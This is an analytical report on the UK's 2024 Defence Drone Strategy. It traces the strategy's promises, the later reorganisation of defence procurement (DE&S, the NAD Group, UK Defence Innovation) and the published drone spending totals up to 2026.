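# The UK Defence Drone Strategy of 2024 and What It Changed in Defence Procurement

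## What the strategy promised and which promises can be checked

On 22 February 2024, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published the Defence Drone Strategy, a short policy paper on how the UK government would buy drones faster and in larger numbers, drawing on what it had learned from arming Ukraine. Much of that buying falls to Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), an executive agency of the ministry. The MOD's press notice for the launch, *New UK strategy to deliver drones to armed forces*, described DE&S as "pivotal" to the strategy's delivery. According to DE&S's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the agency had 11,777 civilian and military staff and 666 live projects, and it spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support in the year to March 2026. Since April 2025 it has been part of the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, which brings together the ministry's teams for science,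 procurement, infrastructure and support.

James Cartlidge, the Conservative Minister for Defence Procurement, presented the strategy at the Maidenhead factory of Malloy Aeronautics, which makes electric drones. The strategy favours small suppliers, but the defence giant BAE Systems had bought Malloy 20 days earlier (Army Technology, 2024). Labour won the general election that July, and in April 2025 its defence minister Maria Eagle (2025) confirmed in *Uncrewed Systems*, a written answer to Parliament, that the MOD was still committed to implementing the strategy.

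### Scope and the lessons from Ukraine

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Drone Strategy* (2024) defines an uncrewed system as the vehicle together with the network, equipment and people needed to control it. The strategy covers aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft. A footnote acknowledges the role of space but excludes space vehicles. The strategy briefly mentions equipment for stopping hostile drones a couple of times but makes no specific commitments on it.

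This is a wide category. The ministry's own examples range from the small underwater vehicles that the Navy uses to find mines to the MQ-9B Protector, a large armed aircraft for the Royal Air Force (RAF). In a count of deliveries, a Protector and a hand-launched quadcopter would each count as one uncrewed system.

The strategy based its case for change on the war in Ukraine. Forces there were using cheap drones in the tens of thousands, and these were defeating far more expensive equipment. Losses were heavy, which favoured designs built on mass-produced commercial technology. The ministry described the levels of electronic warfare, meaning the jamming and deception of radio and navigation signals, as previously unseen. Manufacturers had to keep changing their products to cope, sometimes within weeks or days.

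A case study in the strategy describes how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) bought drones for Ukraine. The MOD and its suppliers, some of them new to defence, provided support around the clock and received data directly from the front. Developers and trials engineers worked in parallel teams with native Ukrainian speakers, making hundreds of software and hardware changes in short bursts as the threat shifted. The MOD wanted this experience to shape how it bought drones for British forces. However, the case study is the ministry's own account, and it doesn't identify the companies or drones or give any costs. Ukraine was also at war, and its soldiers could report a failure the same day, while British units in peacetime produce much less of that feedback.

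### Spiral development

The method behind the case study is spiral development, which means fielding a usable first version quickly and upgrading it repeatedly in service. Cartlidge gave an example in a Commons debate in September 2025, after he had left office. He recalled visiting a small firm in the south of England in autumn 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Use of Drones in Defence Debate*, 2025). Ukraine was using the firm's long-range one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target. Reports from the front reached the firm within days, if not hours, and its engineers immediately adjusted the design. Cartlidge contrasted this with the emails he received daily about delays to large British programmes, and said the strategy was meant to bring the two worlds together.

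The drone strategy gives little detail on how spiral development would work inside the MOD. That detail came six days later in the Ministry of Defence's *Integrated Procurement Model* (2024), which reformed all defence buying. Under this model, a programme delivers a "minimum deployable capability" and then improves it, because a complete solution may arrive too late and already be out of date. In *Defence Procurement Minister oral statement on the Integrated Procurement Model*, James Cartlidge (2024) put the target for a first version at 60–80% of what was possible. He also told MPs that uncrewed systems would be the first category of equipment to go through the new model from end to end.

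Unlike the drone strategy, the procurement model set dates. Programmes starting after 8 April 2024 had default limits of three years for digital projects and five for platforms such as vehicles and aircraft. By the end of 2024, the MOD was due to have reviewed its whole portfolio for programmes that could switch to spiral development, and to have a contracting route ready for them. These dates are only a loose test for drones, because a platform programme that began in April 2024 could deliver nothing until 2029 and still be on time, while the Ukrainian case study describes changes made in days. Existing programmes also stayed on their old terms for contractual reasons, so drones already on contract in February 2024 provide little evidence of whether the reform worked.

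### The four objectives and the next steps

The first objective was to speed up acquisition reform. Besides spiral development, the MOD promised to be open with companies about its requirements and design standards, and to help them predict future demand. It would buy at scale for both Ukraine and the British armed forces, using the combined volume to lower costs.

Under the second objective, a resilient industrial base, the ministry promised stockpiles, secure supplies of key components, and the capacity to raise output in a conflict. It also said it would favour design and production in the UK, lower barriers for small and medium-sized companies, support exports and hold regular industry events.

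The third objective concerned digital architectures, the shared technical rules that let one service's drone pass data to another service's network or weapon. Systems were to be "secure by design" and to use open architecture by default, so that engineers could add or replace parts without rebuilding the whole system. The fourth objective was a culture of innovation. Most of it is vague, but it includes practical commitments to set up controlled test areas in the UK and overseas, and to work with the civil and military aviation regulators so that companies could test their products in Britain.

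The initial priority in the strategy's "next steps" was a joint Ukraine-UK uncrewed systems initiative. British forces were to benefit from the lessons and the larger orders. The Ministry of Defence also said it would keep the public informed of progress, as far as security allowed.

Last came a plan for governance. The Navy, Army and RAF would each keep their own delivery plans, and a new Defence-level body would support all three, with UK Strategic Command, which looks after capabilities that the services share, responsible for integration. The body would work in six areas:

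- research and development
- operational, equipment and market analysis
- digital, integration and security standards
- coordination of testing and evaluation
- policy, regulation and risk
- industrial principles and commercial agility

Suppliers had seen the need for such a strategy. Ed Timpson wrote for the defence company QinetiQ in *The Defence Drone Strategy* (2024) that front-line commands had worked on uncrewed systems for years, with mixed success and often duplicating effort. QinetiQ sells to the MOD and stood to gain from the strategy, but the MOD also listed reducing duplication among its next steps.

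### What the text leaves out

The strategy does not state how many drones British forces would receive, of which types, or by when. The only figure for spending on British drones is a ten-year total, given as over £4.6 billion in the text and £4.5 billion in the press notice, with no breakdown by year, service or type.

Reporters noticed this on the day. In *UK launches Defence Drone Strategy*, Olivia Savage (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Cartlidge, pressed on his top priority, said they "don't have a specific list yet". Shephard Media's *UK unveils $5.7 billion uncrewed systems plan with an eye on Ukraine* described the plan as "thin on concrete procurement". *The UK's Defence Drone Strategy*, from the industry association ADS, welcomed the plan but said the association still wanted to understand how government and companies would work together on it in practice.

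The harshest response was *MoD publish new UK 'Drone Strategy' and its embarrassing, superficial nonsense*, by Drone Wars UK, a group critical of drone warfare. The group counted about four pages of substance and found no timescales, programmes, spending or categories of drone. It was right about timescales but slightly overstated the rest, since the strategy gives the ten-year spending total and Cartlidge's introduction names four uses: naval mine clearance, one-way attack, heavy lift, and intelligence and surveillance. Cartlidge told MPs in the 2025 debate, in the transcript on Parallel Parliament, that the first draft he received had been much shorter than the 12 pages he published, and that this had made him "pretty furious".

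The strategy barely mentions artificial intelligence (AI) either. The term appears only in the glossary, next to a definition of machine learning. The main text does mention autonomous boats for the Commando Force and the RAF's Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, which are drones that can operate alongside crewed aircraft. But the strategy has no rule on which decisions a machine may take, and it doesn't require a person to approve a strike.

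The drone strategy gives no standard for judging whether the MOD kept humans in control. Anyone who wants one has to look in other documents, where the government was dealing with that question. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) recounts that a House of Lords committee had called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment. The government's reply, UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024), came out on 21 February, the day before the drone strategy. The RAF discusses AI and the move towards autonomy in a separate strategy for its collaborative platforms, for which it treats the drone strategy as the "core reference baseline".

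### A checklist

The strategy's promises have no numbers or deadlines attached, so nobody can judge them met or missed as they could the terms of a contract. Most still imply some observable change, which the table describes.

| Promise | Evidence that would show it kept | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at scale for British forces as well as Ukraine | Contracts with quantities, and delivery records that separate British units from Ukraine | No target number, so the only comparison is with earlier years |
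| Develop drones in spirals | One type in British service with dated upgrades weeks or months apart, and a contract that pays for them | Upgrades may be secret |
| Give industry clear requirements and predictable demand | A forward list of needs with dates, followed by matching orders | Events and briefings are easy to hold without orders |
| Build resilient UK production | UK share of output, stock levels, a tested ability to raise production | Stock levels are sensitive |
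| Lower barriers for small firms | Their share of contract value, and the time from bid to contract | Large companies may buy the small ones |
| Set common digital standards | Published standards, and drones from different services sharing data on exercise | A standard on paper does not prove that systems connect |
| Open test areas and ease regulation | Sites in use, and shorter waits for permission to fly | Needs waiting times from before 2024 |
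| Create a Defence-level governance body | A named body with staff, a budget and authority over the services' plans | It can exist without having much influence |
| Keep the public informed | Regular published progress reports | Security exemptions |

The first row needs particular care because ministers have used deliveries to Ukraine as evidence of progress. On 20 May 2024 Cartlidge told the Commons that the MOD was making "excellent progress" on the strategy. He cited 4,000 drones delivered to Ukraine, in the exchange reproduced in Streetguide's *Defence Drone Strategy* (2024). The launch notice three months earlier had already put the UK's donation at over 4,000, and neither figure covers deliveries to British units.

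By October 2024 the MOD had taken some first steps with industry, holding a drone industry day and surveying suppliers, according to Maria Eagle (2024) in *Unmanned Air Vehicles*, another written answer. She added that production in the UK would be a key measure when the ministry chose its drone suppliers. Readers can check whether it was by looking at the contracts awarded since then.

Regulation has moved slowly. When Cartlidge met the main British makers of military drones in June 2023 and asked each for the one thing government could do to help, they all named the civil and military aviation authorities. In February 2026, two years after the strategy, the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) was still gathering evidence on the overlap between civilian and military rules. There has been more progress on places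 to test. The Ministry of Defence's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation* (2026) announced a new site in June 2026, although the site does not by itself shorten the wait for permission to fly.

The MOD set up the governance body, the Defence Uncrewed Systems Design Authority, in 2024. In *Unmanned Air Systems*, Maria Eagle (2025) listed its areas of work as research and development, testing, policy and regulation, security and integration, and making use of knowledge. These match the strategy's six areas fairly closely but leave out industrial and commercial policy. Answering a freedom of information request from Drone Wars UK, the Ministry of Defence (2026) said that on 1 July 2026 the authority had seven civilian posts, no military personnel and an operating budget of about £4.5 million for the year. Five of the seven were specialists supplied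 through an outside staffing framework. The strategy had promised a mechanism involving all three services. They may well take part through committees, but they had no one on the authority's staff.

The same request asked for any report on the authority's work. The ministry confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it because finding it would cost more than the legal limit. It invited a narrower request. In this case, the promise to keep the public informed was poorly kept. The budget goes mainly on staff, with a smaller part for studies and analysis. It cannot cover buying drones in quantity, so the promise to equip British forces at scale depended on DE&S and the front-line commands.

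## Who was responsible for buying the drones

When the MOD published the drone strategy, no single organisation was in charge of buying drones. The front-line commands, chiefly the Navy, Army and RAF, decided what they needed and held most of the equipment budget. DE&S placed the contracts but could not decide on its own to buy drones. A formal agreement with each command set out what DE&S would buy, within what budget and by when. DE&S describes this arrangement in its annual report for 2025-26, the last year in which it applied.

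Between 2024 and 2026 the ministry changed nearly every part of this system.

### The diagnosis of April 2023

Pope and Devine (2023) set out the problem in a nine-slide presentation, *Defence Uncrewed Systems Strategy*, ten months before the strategy came out. Both were officers in the branch of the ministry that handles finance and military capability. The last two slides have the banner of the Future Capability Group (FCG), the DE&S team that tried out and bought novel equipment.

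The officers wrote that the armed forces were not gaining an advantage from uncrewed systems, because innovation was incoherent and the ministry could not buy within four to six months, which they considered fast enough. The result was "an indefinite moratorium on Defence uncrewed spending permissions". The officers did not explain in their slides who had imposed this moratorium or how far it reached. They noted that there was "plenty of money", so a shortage of funds was not the cause.

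One diagram follows a new drone from experiment to service and shows who pays. The chief scientific adviser's budget pays first. The stage where a promising trial has to become an order is labelled "FLC Funded?", where FLC means a front-line command. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) could run a successful trial and still find that no command wanted to pay for the order.

Pope and Devine proposed a "cohering mechanism" for the whole ministry, compulsory use of faster buying methods where they suited the equipment, and a preference for British suppliers. They also warned that extra layers of bureaucracy would be worse than incoherence, so a central body should take on only the tasks that nobody else could do.

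The Defence Drone Strategy described regulation as broadly fit for purpose, which now looks doubtful. Two months later drone makers were asking Cartlidge for help with the rules, and by 2026 the ministry was reviewing them.

### DE&S's part in the strategy

In February 2024 DE&S named the FCG, the mine countermeasures team and the teams for remotely piloted air systems as the ones that would carry out the strategy. Their job was to give companies incentives and to equip the front-line commands quickly. The FCG had the widest range. Its April 2023 slide covers systems from tiny "nano" drones to high-altitude aircraft, as well as swarms and ground vehicles.

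The services continued to set their own requirements. In its strategy for collaborative platforms, the RAF argued that it could not rely on commercial firms alone to develop the more expensive types of drone, because advanced sensors, long-range weapons and stealth also needed military work.

DE&S handled drones for Ukraine differently, supplying them alongside the core equipment programme, partly from existing stores and partly through rapid purchases. The commands therefore did not have to rank those drones against their own ships, tanks and aircraft, which may help explain why DE&S could order so many. By its own count, DE&S delivered over 55,000 uncrewed systems to Ukraine between 2022 and March 2026.

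### The Integrated Procurement Model

The strategy's first objective was to speed up the acquisition reform known as the Integrated Procurement Model, which took effect in April 2024. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Widespread reforms to transform delivery of kit to UK's armed forces* (2024), the model was meant to avoid programmes that were too complex, over budget and late.

The model changed when a project counts as ready. Until then, a service declared "initial operating capability" once it could usefully deploy the equipment, and "full operating capability" later. Cartlidge told MPs that, for programmes using spiral development, he would replace both milestones with the minimum deployable capability.

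In outline, the plan was for experts to advise at the start on technology, exports and how the drone would fit with other equipment. The project team could then fix the cost and delivery date, and challenge companies to offer the best drone within those limits. The first version would draw on components and software already known from the partnership with Ukraine, and the supplier would keep changing it once troops had it.

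Buying drones that will be upgraded needs an unusual kind of contract, because an order for a set number of one design leaves no money for the next version. The Ministry of Defence promised to change its contracts and financial process to allow for upgrades. It also agreed a target with industry to halve the time it takes to reach a contract.

The model did not immediately change who paid. The ministry planned to weigh spending across the whole of defence, and expected to have a system for doing so ready for the next government spending review. In the meantime the commands kept their budgets, and the question marked in Pope and Devine's diagram was still unresolved.

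Some coverage, including Army Technology's *New UK Integrated Procurement Model nears completion* (2024), confused the model with a reorganisation that DE&S was carrying out at the same time. The article took the opening of DE&S's new internal departments as a sign that the model was almost in place. Those departments govern how work moves through DE&S, so their existence does not show that any team had bought a drone in spirals.

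### How the innovation team worked

The reorganisation did affect drones in one way. DE&S had been divided into air, land, ships and strategic enablers, so the commands had several places to take a request. It now had a single entry point for requests, called the Gateway, and a delivery arm for established programmes, called Core. The FCG, renamed Future Capability Innovation (FCI), moved into the Gateway, where it would test new equipment before passing it to Core.

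James Gavin, who led FCI, explained its methods in *Head of UK MoD’s FCI outlines plans, support for industry* (2025), an interview published by the organisers of DSEI, the London arms fair. FCI relied on commercial frameworks, which are lists of approved companies grouped by theme. Once a framework was in place, FCI could sign a contract in days, whereas the traditional route often took more than a month. New companies could join a framework about every six months.

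For immature technology, FCI funded three companies to build a basic working product. It then paid the best two to reach a minimum deployable capability, and chose one for large-scale production and continued upgrades. For more mature products, it bought examples from several companies and tested them against each other. Gavin said small British firms had recently won most of FCI's work. But he accepted that the second method could shut some of them out, because they often need the ministry's money to finish a design.

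Gavin's plans for 2025 show the limits of FCI's position. FCI wanted to run a competition for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and flown using live video from the drone's camera, often to strike a target. FCI had been buying them for Ukraine and had a framework ready to use. But the competition was for the British Army, and Gavin said it depended on the Army's plans. A proposed Army programme for large numbers of small drones was waiting for the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), the Labour government's review of June 2025.

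### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

On 1 April 2025 the MOD reorganised into four parts. DE&S joined the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, and the service chiefs came under a new Military Strategic Headquarters, which combines strategy, operations and planning for the future force. Andy Start, DE&S's chief executive, ran the NAD Group until October, when Rupert Pearce, a former head of the satellite company Inmarsat, took over on a five-year contract. Pearce reports directly to the Defence Secretary, and his duties include speeding up procurement and reducing duplication, according to DE&S's *Rupert Pearce named new UK National Armaments Director*.

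On 1 July 2025, DE&S's innovation team, FCI, moved to UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), a new body that also took in the Defence and Security Accelerator, the Defence Innovation Unit and the commands' own innovation hubs. UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation* promised a ringfenced annual budget, so the team would no longer depend entirely on a command agreeing to pay. UKDI was due to be fully operational by July 2026.

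DE&S became fully integrated into the NAD Group on 1 April 2026. Its board handed its oversight role to an advisory board for the whole Group, and DE&S's interim chief executive left. Its delivery arm became National Armaments Materiel. DE&S remains an executive agency for at least another year, so its staff keep their terms of employment and delegated powers, but they now work under the Group's directors general. The ministry has not decided DE&S's longer-term status.

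The biggest change for drones was in funding. The NAD Group now oversees a single investment budget that replaces eight separate ones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*.

| Period | Who set requirements | Who held the budget | Who placed contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | Front-line commands | Mostly the front-line commands | DE&S, including FCG (later FCI) for novel equipment |
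| April 2025 to March 2026 | Front-line commands, under the Military Strategic Headquarters | Mostly the front-line commands; UKDI had its own fund from July 2025 | DE&S, and UKDI for novel equipment from July 2025 |
| From April 2026 | Military Strategic Headquarters and the commands within it | NAD Group, including UKDI's ringfenced fund | National Armaments Materiel (formerly part of DE&S) and UKDI |

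Before April 2026, a command could blame DE&S for a late drone, and DE&S could reply that the command had not released the money. One organisation now holds the budget and places the contracts, which makes it harder to shift blame this way. Political leadership has been less stable, and Pearce answered to three Defence Secretaries in the summer of 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that John Healey resigned in June and that Wes Streeting had replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, by September.

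### What drone work DE&S still does

DE&S's drone work in the year to March 2026 ranged from large, long-running programmes to urgent orders. The largest asset it delivered by value was development work on weapons for the Protector aircraft, at £631 million. It also awarded a £316 million contract for laser weapons on Navy destroyers, after a test version shot down high-speed drones. At the end of that year, it began helping partners in the Middle East who urgently needed defences against drones.

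Its best example of speed is StormShroud, a drone that supports RAF fighter jets with electronic warfare. DE&S reports that it delivered the fleet in under six months and that the drones "came into operation" with the RAF. But the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, published in June 2026, listed bringing StormShroud into service "this year" as still to be done. The two documents may define service differently, but the six-month figure is not reliable evidence that the capability was complete.

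DE&S's highlights for the year include no purchases of small drones for British soldiers. This is consistent with UKDI having taken over the newer and cheaper types.

DE&S was also overstretched, with planned work exceeding its workforce's capacity by 14.3% against a target of zero. Forecast completion times for fully approved projects grew in all five portfolios it manages for the commands and for strategic programmes. These figures cover every kind of equipment, so they don't show whether drone projects did better or worse than others.

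### The new drone bodies

The government announced a Drone Centre on 2 June 2025, alongside the SDR. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, the centre would help all three services get small drones to the front line faster. It would collect knowledge, develop best practice, deal with changes in the law and manage relations with industry. The ministry left the organisational details for later.

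The centre opened in Swindon on 12 June 2026 as the Uncrewed Systems Centre, in a 545,000-square-foot building called DroneTEX. The Ministry of Defence called it the UK's "focal point" for developing and testing drone technology, and in the same notice called UKDI the ministry's "focal point for innovation". The ministry did not explain how the two divide the work or whether the centre can place orders.

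The Uncrewed Systems Taskforce followed on 30 June 2026. The Defence Investment Plan (DIP), which funds the SDR, pays for both the taskforce and the centre. The taskforce is supposed to work with industry to develop and field autonomous equipment rapidly. The UK government did not name the taskforce's leader or describe its powers in the announcement.

In October 2026 Brigadier Stu Nasse was both deputy head of the Uncrewed Systems Centre and head of the Drone Capability Coalition, which obtains drones for Ukraine, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK and Ukrainian industry unite to accelerate drone innovation* (2026). He could therefore bring lessons from Ukraine directly into British work, which was an aim of the strategy.

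Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), launched the same month as the centre, reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Its first tasks are intelligence analysis and military planning, so it is relevant to drone buying mainly because it suggests ministers still thought the normal procurement process was too slow.

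The Defence Uncrewed Systems Design Authority, the governance body promised in 2024, comes closest to the "cohering mechanism" that Pope and Devine had wanted. Its listed areas of work do not include setting requirements, holding an equipment budget or placing contracts. The ministry did not mention the authority when it announced the Drone Centre, opened the Uncrewed Systems Centre or launched the taskforce, although the Drone Centre's planned work on regulation and shared knowledge overlapped with the authority's.

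### Whether centralising helps

Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst weighed the arguments in *Same, Same but Different* (2025), a commentary on the launch of UKDI for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. They placed UKDI under Strategic Command, whereas the Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* lists it within the NAD Group, but their argument holds either way.

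In their view, the MOD's scattered innovation teams lacked a common direction, and companies would welcome a single point of contact and a clearer idea of demand. They estimated that it usually takes five to six years to get from bid to delivery, by which time a start-up may have gone out of business. The US Defense Innovation Unit, the model for UKDI, takes an average of 120 days to award a prototype agreement. British officials have little incentive to take risks or be flexible with the process, and a central body with a large budget might have enough influence to get the rules changed.

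But Hüsch and Terhorst also warned that centralisation can threaten innovation, because a tightly coordinated organisation may commit to one approach and then find it hard to abandon. Separate teams can try different ideas with different manufacturers. They accepted that independent teams are wasteful, but argued that UKDI should tolerate some of the waste.

The warning applies strongly to drones, because a design can go out of date within weeks. FCI's method of funding three companies and then two offers some protection if UKDI keeps using it, but it still ends with one supplier in production.

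On balance, a central budget is easier to justify than so many central bodies. The budget addresses the gap that Pope and Devine identified, because a drone that does well in trials no longer needs a particular command to fund it, though the drone must still compete with ships and aircraft for money. Since 2024 the ministry has added the design authority, UKDI, the Uncrewed Systems Centre and two taskforces. Of these, only UKDI clearly merged existing teams, so the result is close to the layering that the two officers had warned against.

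In DE&S's 2025 staff survey, scores fell on eight of nine themes, which its chair put down to uncertainty over the reorganisation. The government meanwhile made its plans more dependent on fast buying. In RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), Matthew Savill, the institute's director of military sciences, called the new emphasis on drones a bold bet with "no margin for error if procurement is not speedy". By December 2026 the single budget had existed for only eight months, too short a time to show whether it had made buying faster.

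## How to trace the money

The single budget should make drone spending easier to follow from April 2026. Before then, ministers published only occasional totals, which covered different periods and different kinds of equipment.

### Whether the £4.6 billion was new

The funding announced with the drone strategy seems to be a total of sums the Ministry of Defence had already set aside for drones in existing plans. The ministry's press notice said that "at least £4.5 billion of investment over the next decade" backed the strategy, which readers could easily mistake for new money. The strategy itself was worded more carefully, stating, "We already have a foundation of investment of over £4.6 billion".

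Neither document describes the money as new, but when the Ministry of Defence announced its spending on autonomous systems in June 2025, it said more than £2 billion was "new funding".

In 2025, ministers said the extra £2 billion from the SDR would bring investment in autonomy to about £4 billion over this Parliament, so about £2 billion must already have been in the plans. Spread evenly, £4.6 billion over ten years comes to £2.3 billion over a five-year Parliament. The sums are close, which suggests that Labour started from roughly the same programmes that the Conservatives had counted in 2024. But without a breakdown of either figure, this could be a coincidence. The main evidence that the 2024 money was new is the tone of the launch, at which Cartlidge spoke of "billions in funding".

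In the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), Labour ministers wrote that they had inherited many projects with too little funding or none. They were criticising their opponents and did not name any drone programmes. But if they were right about the wider budget, some of the planned £4.6 billion may never have been affordable.

The launch notice listed drones for Ukraine as a separate expense. The MOD planned to spend more than £200 million on them in 2024-25, out of a £2.5 billion fund for military support to Ukraine.

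### The later totals

In March 2025 an MP asked how much of the £4.6 billion the MOD had spent, and how it expected to spend the rest. Eagle replied on 9 April that she would write once the information was available, and that future spending depended on the SDR. The lack of a ready figure more than a year after the launch is less surprising for a total assembled from many separate programmes than it would be for a dedicated drone fund.

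The SDR came with a £5 billion technology package in June 2025. Janes reported the split as £4 billion for autonomous systems and £1 billion for directed energy weapons, such as lasers. The next month, Eagle could not tell Parliament how much would be spent on drones for the armed forces that financial year. She said the DIP would settle that. The Defence Secretary, John Healey, had promised the DIP for autumn 2025, but the government did not publish it until 30 June 2026.

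The DIP promised over £5 billion for autonomous systems in the four years to March 2030. This sum covers different spending from the £5 billion figure of 2025, because the DIP lists directed energy weapons separately, at £490 million.

| Announcement | Amount | Period | Annual rate if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strategy, February 2024 | Over £4.6 billion | Ten years | £460 million |
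| SDR, June 2025 | About £4 billion | This Parliament, taken as five years | £800 million |
| DIP, June 2026 | Over £5 billion | Four years to March 2030 | £1.25 billion |

The periods overlap, so adding the three totals would count some money more than once. The annual rates are easier to compare. The DIP's is about 2.7 times the strategy's, but how much of that is a real increase depends on what each total includes.

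### What the DIP's £5 billion covers

The DIP lists the programmes behind its figure. Twelve have prices, totalling about £4.83 billion. Three more have no price and may account for the rest of the figure: the Uncrewed Systems Taskforce, equipment for underwater drones under the AUKUS pact with Australia and the United States, and a training area in Canada.

| Type of spending | Main items | Amount | Share of priced items |
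|---|---|---|---|
| Naval systems | Hybrid fleet (£1.3 billion), minehunting (£1.1 billion), carrier aircraft, seabed systems | £2.88 billion | 60% |
| Larger Army systems | Surveillance drones, armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters, ground vehicles | £680 million | 14% |
| Cheap or expendable systems | "Land Lethality Pipeline" (£400 million), one-way attack drones (£210 million) | £610 million | 13% |
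| Uncrewed Systems Centre | The centre and its Swindon site | £310 million | 6% |
| Other air systems | Autonomous jets, drones launched from aircraft | £350 million | 7% |

The Navy gets by far the largest share, but not all of it is for drones. The £1.3 billion fleet will eventually include Common Combat Vessels, the warships meant to control the uncrewed ones. About an eighth of the money goes to the cheap systems that impressed the MOD in Ukraine. That budget line also covers some other expendable weapons. It includes an extra £50 million over twelve months for the Army's RAPSTONE programme, which the UK government said would pay for more FPV drones and for interceptors.

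The list leaves out Protector, which the DIP gives £590 million over the four years in a separate table of aircraft. The 2024 strategy used Protector as an example of British drones, so the £4.6 billion may well have included it. If so, the increase since 2024 is larger than the difference between the annual rates. But if the strategy left out minehunting or the ships that control drones, the increase is smaller.

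Another table in the DIP sets out planned equipment spending on new technology by year. Its lines for "AI and autonomy" and "uncrewed systems" together rise from £710 million in 2026-27 to £1.46 billion in 2029-30. These categories don't match the £5 billion list exactly, but they give a better idea of the pace of spending. If the MOD spends £710 million by March 2027, it will be on plan, even though that is far below the annual average of £1.25 billion.

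The MOD describes these figures as indicative and warns that it may defer, change or cancel programmes. The wider plan also relies on £10.7 billion of savings over the four years, about £8.4 billion of which comes from proposals the ministry classes as less developed. If the savings fall short, drone programmes will have to compete with other defence programmes for the remaining money. The government has also changed, and the MOD's web page for *The Defence Investment Plan* now labels the document as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

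The MOD has to report to Parliament each year on progress against the DIP and on any changes to its spending plans. The first report is due by July 2027. If it uses the same list of programmes, readers can compare planned and actual spending on British drones line by line.

### What the MOD has spent

An MP asked about spending since 5 July 2024, the day after the general election. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied on 3 December 2025 that the MOD had spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems, including over £300 million on research and development. His answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

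The Ministry of Defence used the same £450 million in June 2026, this time describing it as spending "since July 2024". The annual rate therefore depends on when the count stopped:

| Assumed period | Months | Annual rate | Total expected at £460 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to December 2025 | 17 | About £320 million | About £650 million |
| July 2024 to June 2026 | 23 | About £235 million | About £880 million |

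Both rates are well below the strategy's £460 million. The higher one is more plausible, because the MOD probably reused an old figure in June 2026. Otherwise it would have spent almost nothing on drones for six months.

Even £320 million may be too low. Pollard's sentence ended with "over the last year". If that phrase covered the whole £450 million, the MOD was spending at almost exactly the rate implied in 2024. The later wording, "since July 2024", makes this less likely. But ministers gave no end date for the accounts behind the figure, and an earlier end date would also mean a higher rate.

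The comparison is rough for other reasons too. The strategy did not commit the MOD to equal yearly amounts, and the MOD expected spending to accelerate, so a slow start would be consistent with the strategy. Pollard confirmed in April 2026 that the £450 million excluded support for Ukraine.

Large programmes are a bigger problem. DE&S delivered £631 million of Protector weapons work in 2025-26, more than the £450 million the MOD said it had spent on all uncrewed systems since the election. The value of such work can include many years of payments, so the two figures measure different things. Still, the £450 million probably leaves out at least part of Protector's cost. If the £4.6 billion included the aircraft and the £450 million did not, some of the apparent shortfall comes from how the ministry counted. The MOD was probably spending below the strategy's average rate, but these figures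 aren't enough to prove it.

About two-thirds of the money went on research and development. That left around £150 million for procurement, or a little over £100 million a year if the count stopped in December 2025. The MOD had planned to spend more than that on drones for Ukraine in 2024-25 alone. Research is necessary for new designs, and some prototypes may reach British units. But the strategy had promised to buy drones at scale for British forces, and the £150 million is a better measure of progress on that promise than the £450 million total.

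UKDI's spending raises a similar question. Rozouvan, in *UKDI to invest GBP142 million in unmanned systems*, reported in December 2025 that the new body planned to invest more than £142 million in its first year. Of this, £30 million was for technology to stop hostile drones. Her examples included:

- £25 million to deliver Excalibur, an extra-large underwater vehicle for the Navy
- £20 million for laser weapons
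- £12 million to develop a drone launched from aircraft
- £7.5 million for Proteus, an experimental uncrewed helicopter
- £5 million for prototypes of drones to work alongside Army helicopters

By June 2026 the MOD was describing the £142 million as money already invested "to scale up production of drones and anti-drone weapons". The examples account for about half of the total and are mostly development work. The rest may have gone on production, but the ministry's announcement contained no breakdown. It also did not make clear whether the £142 million was part of the £450 million, so adding the two could count the same spending twice.

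### The dispute over a procurement freeze

Cartlidge blamed the Treasury for the lack of orders. In June 2025, he told MPs that his plan to build up a British drone industry had been "completely stymied by the procurement freeze effectively in place since the election" (Parallel Parliament, *National Armaments Director Debate*, 2025).

Cartlidge explained what he meant in the September debate on drones, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025). He said that when Labour took office, the Treasury "put a clamp on procurement" to control spending within the year. Cartlidge, a former Treasury minister, called this very common. He said the Treasury had often tried it under the Conservatives, but their defence secretaries had pushed back. After the clamp, he said, companies were left waiting for one announcement after another, including the SDR and the DIP. As evidence, he cited a written answer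 showing that Labour had ordered only three drones for British forces in its first financial year.

Al Carns, the veterans minister, replied for the government. He did not directly address the claim about the Treasury, but pointed to the plan to more than double spending on autonomous systems. He cautioned that a drone on the front line in Ukraine could be out of date within six weeks, so a ten-year contract might commit the forces to the wrong design. He added that if the three services bought separately, their drones might not work together.

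Cartlidge had already suggested that the MOD place a "training order" with British companies, large enough for the Army to start practising with drones at scale. The designs would age, but by then soldiers and small firms would be working together on the next version. He thought tens of millions of pounds would make a difference. This answers Carns's worry about obsolescence well, but it does less to address the risk of incompatible systems.

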